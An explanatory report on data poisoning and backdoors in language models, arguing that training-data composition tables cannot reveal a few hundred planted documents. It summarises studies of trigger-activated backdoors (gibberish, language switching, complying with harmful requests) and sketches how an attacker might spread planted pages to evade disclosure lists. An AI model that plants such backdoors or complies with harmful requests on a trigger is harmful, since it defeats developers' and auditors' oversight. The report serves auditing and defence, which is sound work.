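# Small fractions of training data with outsized effects on model behavior, and what they mean for reviews of data composition

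## What a review of training data composition assumes

A training corpus is the body of text on which developers train a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants. Its composition is the breakdown of that text by source, language, topic or type. Outsiders usually see this in a composition summary, a table or statement giving the percentage of text that comes from web pages, computer code, books and so on. Auditors, customers, regulators and a company's own risk staff read these summaries for an idea of how the model will behave. Experiments have shown that a few hundred documents, or a small set of examples late in training, can change a model's behavior without changing any percentage in the table.

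### How developers train a language model

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Its training text comes in documents, such as web pages, scientific papers and files of code. The model consists of weights, billions of numbers that set how strongly each part of a network acts on the next. Training adjusts these weights. Language models learn their tasks from data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, whereas ordinary software follows instructions that a programmer wrote.

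*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents how the Allen Institute for AI and its partners collected data before training a family of models. They released all the training data. They started with 252.6 billion web documents and removed 84.6% of them with filters for spam, length, language and the like. Removing duplicates reduced the rest to 9.7 billion. The team also scored pages for quality with a classifier trained on examples of good and bad text. Those examples helped decide which pages went into the training data, but a composition table doesn't list them.

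Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Olmo 3 was pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not yet behave like an assistant. Olmo 3's developers followed pretraining with midtraining, which is more training of the same kind on 100 billion tokens of selected mathematics, code, questions with answers and worked reasoning. They then trained the model on long documents.

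Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the data are prompts paired with answers for the model to imitate. In preference training, the data are pairs of answers with the better one marked. Anthropic, for example, engages crowd workers through outside platforms to make these choices. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a reward makes the good ones more likely in future. The reward may come from human judgments or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs correctly. The developer supplies the prompts and a way of scoring answers, but the model writes much of the text it learns from during training, so that text is not part of any corpus.

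These stages differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 150 billion tokens for Olmo 3's middle stages and 45 billion for its post-training. Post-training is therefore about 0.7% of all the tokens, including the 5.93 trillion of pretraining, though this stage teaches the model how to answer a user. Many developers also keep fine-tuning after release, so a table drawn up for the original corpus can be out of date for the model in use.

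### Why reviewers turn to the data

Most professional model validators learned their work on a different kind of model. A bank's prepayment model, for instance, predicts how many homeowners will pay off their mortgages early. Its documentation may include the assumption that early repayment picks up once market interest rates fall one percentage point below the borrower's rate. A validator can dispute that threshold, compare it with past repayments, or test how changing it affects the forecast. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes such models as having inputs, transformations and outputs that a bank can know when it registers them. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* of April 2026, which excludes generative AI, accordingly lists a model's assumptions and data selection among the things a validator assesses.

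A language model's developers record choices such as the size of the network and the length of training, but nobody wrote down how the model should treat a customer who asks for a refund or a programmer who asks for a shortcut. Whatever determines how the model responds in these cases is in the weights, where a reader cannot look it up, so reviewers examine the training data.

Companies that buy and build these systems give much the same reason. *Unmitigated?*, a 2026 study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes IBM as warning that users, model validators and auditors find it hard to understand and trust a model without access to the content of its training data. In the same study, Citigroup complains that most developers do not disclose their data at all. Some disclose only the kinds of source. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude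 Mythos 5.1 lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models, but does not give the share of each. A reviewer who has a table with percentages therefore has comparatively good information.

The substitution still has a weakness, because a list of sources isn't enough to work out anything about a model's behavior. A reviewer would also need some idea of how data shapes behavior. With a prepayment model, by contrast, a validator can use a written assumption to work out what the model will forecast.

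### The premise of proportional influence

The table below describes an invented corpus of 260 billion tokens.

| Source | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 202.8 billion | 78.0% |
| Code | 31.2 billion | 12.0% |
| Books | 22.1 billion | 8.5% |
| Encyclopedias | 3.9 billion | 1.5% |
| Total | 260.0 billion | 100.0% |

Real tables look similar. In Olmo 3's pretraining mix, web pages make up 76.1%, academic documents 13.6%, code 6.89% and encyclopedic text 0.04%.

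Readers of the last column will tend to assume that each source influences the model roughly in proportion to its share. Under that assumption, the invented model is mostly a product of the web, code matters eight times as much as encyclopedias, and sources too small to have a row can be ignored.

There are decent grounds for thinking so. Pretraining reduces the model's average prediction error over all the tokens it sees, and in an average each source counts according to its share:

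L = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

In the formula L = Σ pᵢLᵢ, L is the average error on the whole corpus, pᵢ is the share of source i, and Lᵢ is the average error on text from that source. Training reduces L, and doubling the share of code doubles what code contributes to it. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that the proportions of the sources substantially affect performance. Ettinger and colleagues trained many small models on different mixtures before choosing their own.

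*TiKMiX* (2025), a paper on choosing data mixtures, expresses something very close to the premise as a formula. It measures the influence of each source separately, multiplies it by the source's share, and adds up the results to predict the influence of the whole mixture. The paper compares these predictions with measurements on 254 mixtures, made by scaling each source's original proportion by a random factor between one half and two. That range is sensible for planning a corpus, but it is far from the case of a few hundred documents inside one source.

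Even that formula multiplies a source's share by its measured influence, which can differ between sources. The Olmo 3 developers allow for this. They think small sources may have little effect in pretraining and are better kept for midtraining. They also observe that task data, such as question-and-answer pairs, tends to have an outsized effect on evaluation results.

A more serious difficulty is that the model's response to a rare kind of input, such as one that appears in a millionth of the corpus, can change completely while the average error hardly moves. Shares of the training data are a reasonable starting point for predicting whether a model will be good at Python, but a much poorer guide to how it will respond to a particular phrase in a prompt.

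### Poisoned data and backdoors

The clearest examples of that second kind of question come from computer security. Poisoned data are training examples that someone has placed or built to give the model a behavior its developer does not want. Clean data are examples that do not carry the unwanted behavior, though they may still be false, biased or badly written.

Some poisoning makes a model generally worse, which ordinary tests can detect. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, the trigger. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives an example from image recognition in which a small square of white pixels, added to any picture, makes the model assign the label the attacker chose. In a language model, the trigger is often a word or phrase. NIST adds that an effective trigger has to be rare in normal use, or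 the odd behavior would keep appearing and make users suspicious. So a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to type it by chance.

Researchers usually report a backdoor's strength as an attack success rate, the percentage of triggered test inputs on which the planted behavior appears. The criterion for success varies, even within one paper. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used different criteria for several backdoors. For one that made a model switch from English to German, they counted the outputs that changed language. For one that made a model comply with harmful requests, they had GPT-4o judge whether each answer complied. For one that made the model produce gibberish, they used no percentage. Instead, they measured how much the trigger raised the text's perplexity, a gauge of how improbable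 its tokens are, and treated a rise of more than 50 as a success. If one study reports a rate of 90% and another reports 60%, the difference may be due more to how they counted successes than to the backdoors themselves.

Clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy are also worth checking when a paper reports them. Clean accuracy is the percentage of inputs without the trigger on which the model behaves normally. Near-trigger accuracy is the same percentage for inputs that contain something resembling the trigger. When both are high, the backdoor rarely activates without the exact trigger, so routine testing will probably miss it.

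### Planted documents, small fine-tuning sets and rare passages

Backdoors are only part of the matter, and it helps to keep apart three situations in which a little data might do a lot.

Security researchers are concerned with planted documents. An outsider writes text for the model's developer to collect, usually from the public web, and hides it among billions of ordinary pages. The developer does not know it is there, and in a composition table it falls under "web text" with everything else from the web. Outsiders can also plant data later, since developers often gather fine-tuning examples from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work that put backdoors into models through supervised fine-tuning and through human preference data.

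A small fine-tuning set can have outsized effects without any attacker. The developer, or a customer adapting a finished model, chooses a few thousand examples of one task and knows where they are, but their effect may spread unexpectedly far beyond that task. A table of pretraining data will omit the set, while a table of the fine-tuning data alone may show it as 100%. Neither table helps much, because a reviewer needs to know what the examples have in common and whether the model could have learned a broader lesson from them than the developer intended.

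Rare ordinary passages are even harder to identify. They came in with the crawl, as a handful of forum threads or an unusual set of stories might, without anyone planting or selecting them, so reviewers have no trigger or author's plan to look for. Getting evidence that such a passage caused a particular behavior requires tracing the behavior back to the data or retraining without the passage, and both take a lot of compute.

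A finding about one of these situations may not apply to the others. An experiment with planted gibberish is weak evidence about a customer's fine-tuning set, and a filter that catches planted text may miss a rare ordinary passage because nothing about it looks wrong.

### What disappears when the table is rounded

The planted-document case allows an exact calculation. The poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used for the gibberish backdoor averaged 1,680 tokens. That is not a conspicuous length: documents in the pool from which the Olmo 3 developers drew their pretraining text average about 930. For 250 of them,

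250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

If all 250 documents were added to the invented corpus as extra web text, the web row would grow from 202.8 billion tokens to 202.80042 billion. Its share would rise from 78% to about 78.00004%, which the table would still show as 78.0%. If they replaced other web pages of the same total length, no figure would change, even before rounding. Even the smallest row, encyclopedias, is more than 9,000 times as large as the planted text. The same documents would make up about 0.000007% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's.

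Whether any of this matters depends on whether a behavior follows the examples' share of the data or their number. Earlier research on pretraining poisoning assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus, 0.1% in one case. For a corpus of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would require about 155,000 documents of the length given above, and a larger corpus would require more, so size would offer some protection. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to plant their backdoor in a 13-billion-parameter model trained on a corpus of that size.

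The table groups text by source, so the planted documents are counted with the rest of the web text, and more decimal places would not reveal them. A reviewer needs other evidence, and the experiments differ in what they support. Someone who knows how they were done can judge when a small share is reassuring and when it is irrelevant, how much later training or extra clean data is likely to have weakened an effect, and which searches of the data or tests of the finished model are worth requesting from a developer.

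## What composition summaries record and what they can predict

The invented table above gives more detail than most of what a reviewer will receive. European and Californian law both require developers to describe their training data publicly, but neither requires the percentage that comes from each source. US bank supervisors don't require it either. Reviewers get these percentages mainly from developers who choose to publish them, as the Olmo 3 team did.

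### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form providers must fill in. The form covers all stages of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. The Commission designed it mainly for people with legal rights in the data, such as writers who want to know whether a developer used their work. To protect trade secrets, the Commission does not require providers to disclose the exact mix of sources.

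For text, the form requires the following:

| Kind of data | What the provider reports | Quantities |
|---|---|---|
| All text | Types of content, languages, latest collection date | One of three size bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, over 10 trillion |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset, a general description of the rest | "Large" means over 3% of all the public text datasets used |
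| Licensed data | Whether there is any | None |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | None |
| Pages the provider crawled | Crawlers, dates, types of site, list of domains | Top 10% of domains by amount of text; for small and medium-sized companies, 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower |
| User data | Whether there is any, and from which services | None |
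| Synthetic data | Whether there is any, and which models generated it | None |
| Anything else | A description | None |

The middle size band is so wide that a provider would tick the same box for the invented corpus and for Olmo 3's pretraining corpus, which is more than 20 times as large. Providers also measure the data after filtering and before training, and the form has no field for repetition. A provider that trained on its encyclopedias four times and its web pages once would fill in the form the same way as one that used everything once.

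Because of the 3% threshold, a reviewer cannot assume that a developer used only the datasets named in the summary. If the invented corpus consisted entirely of public datasets, the threshold would be 7.8 billion tokens, so the encyclopedias, at 3.9 billion, would not have to be named even if they were a single dataset. The summary covers all stages of training together, so a public fine-tuning set must be named only if it exceeds 3% of a total that includes pretraining data. All of Olmo 3's post-training data makes up about 0.7% of its tokens.

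Even this information may not be available yet. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched exhaustively and found five summaries published as of January 12, 2026, none from a major provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, enforcement starts on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish. A provider that trains its model further has to update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data changes it materially, so a reviewer should compare the summary's date with the model version in use.

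Blankvoort and colleagues also built a scoring system for these documents, with 242 measures of qualities such as clarity, completeness and ease of access. A high score means the provider has filled in the form well, which is useful to a copyright holder, but a reader may still be unable to work out how the model will behave.

### Adding 420,000 tokens to the European form

Suppose an attacker adds 250 documents, totaling 420,000 tokens, to the web text in the invented corpus. Most of the form stays the same. The corpus still falls in the range of 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. If the documents look like ordinary web pages, the descriptions of languages and content types don't change either. If the documents came in a snapshot from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, the provider still names the snapshot and doesn't have to list the websites in it.

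The remaining item is the list of domains, which applies when the provider did its own crawling. Whether the list changes depends on where the attacker put the documents. Suppose the 202.8 billion tokens of web text come from 10 million domains (another invented figure), and the provider must list the largest million. The smallest domain on the list can hold at most 202,800 tokens, because a million domains larger than that would exceed the total. If the attacker put all 420,000 planted tokens on one new domain, that domain would therefore be on the list. The reviewer would see an unfamiliar name among a million, and the list would not give the domain's size.

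A more careful attacker would spread the documents out. Placing one document on each of 250 existing sites would add 1,680 tokens per site, which would change the list only if it pushed a site over the cutoff. Using 250 newly registered domains would lengthen the list by a tenth of that number, or 25 names, but those places would most likely go to ordinary sites that had just missed the cutoff. Documents on a large blogging platform would count toward the platform's domain, which is probably already on the list.

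A small company's list is even shorter. A small company with data from 10 million domains would have to name only the 1,000 largest, so even the single domain with 420,000 tokens would appear only if it was among them.

### California's law and voluntary datasheets

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers who offer generative AI systems to the state's public to post documentation on their websites. The law covers systems released as far back as 2022, and developers must post documentation again before releasing a new system or a substantial modification. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* lists a "high-level summary of the datasets" first among the required contents.

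The main quantity developers must report under the law is the number of data points in their datasets, which they may give in general ranges. They must also describe the types of data, name the sources or owners of the datasets, and provide information on copyright, personal information, cleaning, collection dates and the use of synthetic data. The law has no size threshold like the EU's 3% and no rule on how finely developers must divide their data into datasets. Conventus Law, a legal publisher, points out that the law does not define "high-level" and provides no compliance mechanism.

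A number of data points covers the whole corpus, although it sounds more like a count of particular documents than anything in the European form does. At about 930 tokens per document, the average for the pool behind Olmo 3, the invented corpus would contain about 280 million documents. Adding 250 documents would increase that total by less than one in a million, which is too small a change to show in any general range.

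Datasheets can be more informative. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed them in 2018 as a questionnaire for dataset creators. The questions cover why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, and who maintains it. On composition, the creators give the number of examples of each type, explain whether the dataset is a sample from something larger, and list known errors and redundancies. Researchers at Google later developed data cards, which hold similar information in a more structured format.

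Each datasheet describes one dataset, so a reviewer of a language model would need many of them, along with a record of how much of each dataset the developer used. A datasheet may be the best document available for a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples, because the set gets its own description even if it is much smaller than the pretraining corpus. But a dataset's creators can report only what they know, so if someone planted documents in their web crawl without their knowledge, the datasheet's list of known errors will not include them.

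Datasheets are also voluntary, and voluntary documentation is often missing. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, the equivalent of a datasheet for models.

### What bank supervisors require

In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that US banks followed in validating their models for the next fifteen years. In the guidance, known as SR 11-7 after the number of its letter, the Federal Reserve called for "rigorous assessment of data quality and relevance" when a bank develops a model.

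The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a letter dated April 17, replaces SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, rescinds the OCC's own copy of that guidance and its examiners' handbook on the subject. Review procedures that still cite SR 11-7 need updating.

The new text keeps the review of conceptual soundness, in which a validator judges whether a model's design, including its data selection, makes sense for its purpose. The validator also examines the quality and amount of evidence from development. For the mortgage prepayment model described earlier, the validator might check whether the loans in the development data resemble the bank's own loans and cover a period of falling interest rates.

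Under the guidance, testing may also include a critical assessment of data quality and relevance, and monitoring continues that work once the model is in use. When a bank buys a model, the Federal Reserve considers it sound practice to understand the data behind the model, but acknowledges that the vendor may withhold that data as proprietary. The guidance sets no minimum sample, no required breakdown by source and no threshold for leaving a source out. It is not binding, and the agencies will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it.

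The guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that act with some independence). The agencies left banks to choose suitable controls for these systems using their existing risk management. They also announced plans to request information on how banks use AI.

On November 4, 2026, the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for its examiners, which applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Its title uses "super intelligence", the current federal term for AI of every kind. As Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains, the framework does not create requirements or supervisory expectations for banks. It does show what examiners may look at, including data quality, representativeness and lineage (the record of where data came from and what happened to it afterward).

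Representativeness is close to the idea of proportional influence. A lender would want it for a credit model, since a model developed on city borrowers may do badly with farmers. But a corpus can represent the web well and still contain 250 planted documents. Lineage is more relevant to planted documents, if the record covers individual documents. Elsewhere in the framework, the OCC suggests that monitoring may cover average performance and also rare events that could cause material harm. A reviewer at a bank could cite that passage when asking for more than a composition table.

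### What shares predict well

Good evidence supports planning a corpus by percentages. Much of it comes from data mixing laws, which are formulas for predicting a model's loss from the proportions of its training data. Loss measures prediction error. For a single token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Researchers average it over text they kept out of training.

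*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the general form, which in the notation used earlier is:

Lᵢ = fᵢ(p, N, D)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on held-out text from source i, p is the list of shares, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. Each source has its own formula, which a developer finds by training small models on different mixtures and fitting a curve to the results. The developer then calculates which shares should give the lowest loss on the text that matters most, and uses those shares to train the large model.

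Jiasheng Ye and colleagues proposed one such curve in *Data Mixing Laws* (2024):

Lᵢ = cᵢ + kᵢ exp(tᵢ₁p₁ + tᵢ₂p₂ + … + tᵢₙpₙ)

The constant cᵢ is the loss that no change of mixture will remove, and kᵢ sets the scale of the rest. Each tᵢⱼ measures how much text from source j helps or hurts predictions on source i, so the formula can represent, for example, code improving a model's mathematics. Ye and colleagues used their law to choose a mixture for a model with 1 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. The model did about as well as one trained for 48% more steps on the standard mixture.

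The method also works for larger models and for text outside the training mix. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) fitted its laws on small runs, then used them to choose the shares of seven sources for a model with 7 billion weights, trained on 150 billion tokens. It also trained a second model of the same size with shares chosen to reduce loss on OpenHermes, a collection of instructions and answers outside the seven sources.

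Shares also help predict how well a model handles different languages. For *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* (2024), Yifei He and colleagues trained more than 100 models on 23 languages. They found that, with model and corpus size fixed, the loss on a family of related languages depended on that family's share of the data and hardly at all on how the rest was split among the other families. The shares they worked out using models with 85 million parameters also suited models with 1.2 billion.

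In *RegMix* (2024), Qian Liu and colleagues tested whether data composition can predict benchmark performance. They trained 512 tiny models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture for a model a thousand times larger. That model did better than the 64 others of its size that they trained for comparison. Scores on a single task varied by up to 14.6% depending on the mixture. General web text correlated more strongly with good benchmark results than Wikipedia did, although most people would call Wikipedia the better source.

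A reviewer checking whether a model will handle a language such as Portuguese should read the composition table together with the total token count. One percent of 6 trillion tokens is 60 billion, which is six times as much text as 10% of a 100-billion-token corpus.

### Why the average leaves rare behavior open

All of these results concern averages over a lot of text or many test questions. To see how little such an average reveals about a rare input, divide the text into one particular kind, with share ε, and everything else:

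L = (1 − ε) × L(everything else) + ε × L(this kind)

Suppose a mixing law predicts the overall loss L to within 0.002, which would be very accurate, and the model performs on everything else exactly as predicted. The loss on this one kind of text can then be off by at most 0.002 ÷ ε. For code, at 12% of the invented corpus, that is about 0.017, which is still tight. For encyclopedias, at 1.5%, it is about 0.13. For the 420,000 planted tokens, it is more than 1,200. A model that assigned equal probability to 100,000 possible tokens would have a loss of only about 11.5, so a limit of 1,200 rules out practically nothing. The model could have learned nothing from the planted documents or memorized them, and the prediction would hold either way.

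That calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the text used to measure the loss contains some of the rare kind. Held-out text usually won't contain an attacker's trigger. In that case ε is zero, and the measured loss gives no information about the triggered behavior. Benchmarks have the same limitation if none of their questions contains the trigger.

The mixing law would not help detect the planted text either. In the formula from Ye and colleagues, raising a source's share by 0.0000016 with a coefficient of −10 multiplies the part of the loss that depends on the mixture by 0.999984. The planted text also has no coefficient of its own, because the developer fitted the law to whole sources such as "web text". There was no reason for the proportion of the attacker's documents to vary separately from the rest of the web text in the training data of the small models used for fitting.

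The model still trains on every planted document it receives. If the documents all pair the same unusual phrase with the same continuation, each one adjusts the weights in a similar direction. Ordinary pages seldom contain the phrase, so the model can learn the pairing without getting worse at predicting those pages.

A model usually responds to a rare input, such as a gardening question it has never seen, much as it responds to similar inputs, so its training on common text is a reasonable guide to its behavior. This is no longer true when a few examples have taught the model to treat some unusual feature of the input as an exception, and a reviewer cannot tell from the shares or the average loss whether that has happened.

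## Deciding whether to measure by count or by share

Most poisoning studies can't show whether a planted behavior depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the data, because they keep the training set the same size. In a set of 5,000 examples, going from 50 poisoned examples to 100 also raises their share from 1% to 2%. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to vary the size of the set as well.

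### The same documents in larger and larger corpora

Souly and colleagues did this for pretraining. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). They used about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be roughly the best use of a fixed amount of computing power, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the corpus. They repeated every run with three random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training, for 72 models in all.

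The poisoned documents taught the gibberish backdoor described earlier. The team chose this backdoor because they could measure it right after pretraining, before a model had learned to follow instructions. They tested each model on the openings of 300 ordinary texts, with and without the trigger.

With 100 documents, the backdoor failed at every size. With 250, it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200, far above the threshold of 50. At 1,680 tokens per document, those counts correspond to the following shares:

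| Model | Training tokens | Share of 100 documents (failed) | Share of 250 documents (worked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0014% | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00042% | 0.00105% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.00012% | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.000065% | 0.00016% |

The 250 documents' share of the training data falls almost 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, and the backdoor still works. In the smallest model, 100 documents were not enough, even though their share was almost nine times that of the 250 that worked in the largest, so no single percentage could be the threshold for both models.

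Souly and colleagues use two opposing effects to explain why an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share. A larger model trains on more clean text for every poisoned document, which might weaken the poison's effect. But larger models also learn more from each example, so they need fewer poisoned ones. In the main runs the model and the corpus grew together, so those runs can't show how strong each effect is. The runs with half and twice the usual text are more useful because they varied the amount of clean text fourfold without changing the model's size. Success still depended on the number of poisoned documents, so dilution seems weak, at least over that range.

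The term "near-constant" in the paper's title allows for some variation in the number of poisoned documents required. The team tried only three counts, so the number required could be anywhere between 100 and 250 at each model size. It could even double between the smallest and the largest model without changing which runs passed. A large increase is unlikely, though, because the backdoor appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents at each size during training. With 500 poisoned documents, the results for all sizes overlapped throughout training.

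### Poison rate, timing and density

To check other explanations with less compute, the team resumed the pretraining of Pythia 6.9B, an open model whose developers published copies saved at many points in its training. They started from the halfway point and mixed in examples of the language-switching backdoor instead. The poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, depending on the run. At 0.1%, a model must train on 50 times as much text as at 5% to get the same number of poisoned examples. The attack success rate was nevertheless similar in all the runs after training on the same number.

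The amount of clean text a model had already read made little difference either. The team took copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and just before the end. They trained each copy on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each update of its weights. All three copies had a strong backdoor after four batches.

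The model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when their density in a batch was 50% than when it was 10%. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps, or updates, on poisoned data. Pythia's batches hold 1,024 examples, so 512 poisoned examples contribute to a single update at 50% density and to five updates at 10%.

The team left this hypothesis for future work and expects density to matter little in a real attack. A rough calculation supports that expectation. Pythia's batches contain about 2.1 million tokens, so a corpus of 260 billion tokens would fill about 124,000 batches. If an attacker's 250 documents were scattered at random, nearly every one would be the only poisoned document in its batch.

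### Fine-tuning with more and more clean data

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. As they raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success rate for a given number of poisoned examples hardly changed.

They found much the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. For the language-switching backdoor, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest set and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest.

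The team also fitted a formula to the Llama results. In it, β is the number of poisoned examples, n is the size of the set, and ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−(0.86^β))

Solving this for a success rate of 80% gives about 30 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 34 in a set of 100,000, so the number required grows extremely slowly with the size of the set. The formula is best read as a description of these runs, since the team warns that many functions fit the same points and that small changes to the data can produce a different equation.

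The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, had a much larger effect than the clean data. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, raising the rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. A customer who fine-tunes at a high learning rate may therefore need to worry about datasets that would be harmless at a lower one.

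In the Llama experiment, the team included one harmful request without the trigger, paired with a refusal, for every poisoned example. All the other clean data consisted of harmless instructions. Adding more of these instructions steeply reduced the poisoned share of the whole set, but half of the harmful requests always carried the trigger. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if the set contained 20 ordinary refusals for every poisoned example.

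### Preference data, where the share may matter

Preference data come closer to that case. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) used about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset in which people picked the less harmful of two answers. They reversed the choice in some of these comparisons and added a trigger, hoping to make a chat model comply with any harmful request containing the trigger. When 5% of the comparisons are poisoned, there are 19 clean ones of the same general kind for each poisoned one.

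In preference training, a reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the chat model then writes answers and learns from the reward model's scores. The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poisoning, the 7-billion-parameter version ranked the safer answer higher in 73% of triggered test pairs. When 212 comparisons, or 0.5% of the training data, were poisoned, it did so in only 42.5%.

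The finished chat model was much harder to affect. The backdoor appeared only when poisoned comparisons reached 5% of the data (about 2,100 comparisons), and this threshold was the same for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. A backdoor limited to requests about one harmful topic worked at 3%.

Rando and Tramèr suggest that the share of poisoned data matters more than the count of poisoned examples in this case. They base this on a run that made two passes over data that was 3% poisoned. The chat model was trained on poisoned prompts about 2,550 times, more than in one pass at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker.

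That is thin evidence for a rule about shares. Seeing about 1,275 prompts twice differs from seeing 2,550 different ones. The dataset size also stayed the same throughout, so the threshold could be 2,100 examples rather than 5%. Preference training also differs from ordinary fine-tuning in a way that may explain the resistance regardless of share, because the attacker can't write the answers that the chat model learns from. The model has to produce a harmful answer itself before a corrupted reward can reinforce it. For now, a reviewer of preference data has reason to want both the count and the share.

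### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Souly and colleagues' explanation depends on larger models learning from fewer examples. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) provide some support for this in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each poisoned set had 5,000 examples, and 25 to 100 of them were harmful.

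After five passes through the data, larger models had generally learned more of the unwanted behavior. The trend was statistically significant for compliance with harmful requests and for political bias. It was in the same direction but not significant for a backdoor that made models write insecure code (p = 0.13). In Google's Gemma 2 family, however, larger models were less susceptible. Bowen and colleagues think this may be because of how Google trained the models, or because the smallest Gemma 2 is unusually vulnerable.

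The size of the set never changed, so count and share always moved together. The study is evidence about model size but doesn't help in choosing between the two measures.

Other work on the effect of model size is mixed. Alexander Wan and colleagues, in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), used 100 poisoned examples and found that a 3-billion-parameter model misclassified text more than twice as often as one with 770 million. *ToxScreen* (2026) covers models from 1 to 70 billion parameters and finds no steady pattern. A backdoor that causes misclassification succeeded almost always in models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, but only 2% to 15% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B. That Llama model was also the most susceptible to a backdoor that suppresses refusals. The models come from different families, which could hide an effect of size. Still, a reviewer shouldn't treat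 a model's size, large or small, as a reason to worry less about poisoned examples.

### Newer tests of the count

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 fine-tuning runs of a 4-billion-parameter agent. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met that standard, even when nearly half of the set was poisoned. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples. When they grouped the runs by the share of poisoned examples, they saw no steady trend.

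This agrees with the earlier result that count matters more than share, although the clean data varied only fourfold. The number itself is very different from 50 or 250. Near the threshold, success also depended heavily on the random seed. Four runs that differed only in seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

The ratio of poisoned to clean examples affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors appeared on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger. When most examples were poisoned, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. So the ratio helps determine whether ordinary testing will reveal a backdoor, though the count may determine whether the model learns it.

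Neither count nor share is enough to explain the results of Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in *Homeopathic Learning*. They fine-tuned small models on lists of numbers written by another model instructed to answer in German. The lists contain no German, but a model trained on them can start answering in German when a certain name appears in the prompt.

In two of the team's tests on Gemma 3 4B, poisoned lists made up 2.5% of the data. The model never answered in German with 750 poisoned lists out of 30,000, but it did so 92% of the time in a single run with 2,500 out of 100,000. Because the share was the same, this difference favors measuring by count. But 5,000 poisoned lists had no effect on another model, Qwen3 8B, until the team added clean lists. With 100,000 clean lists, it answered in German 72% of the time, even though the number of poisoned lists hadn't changed.

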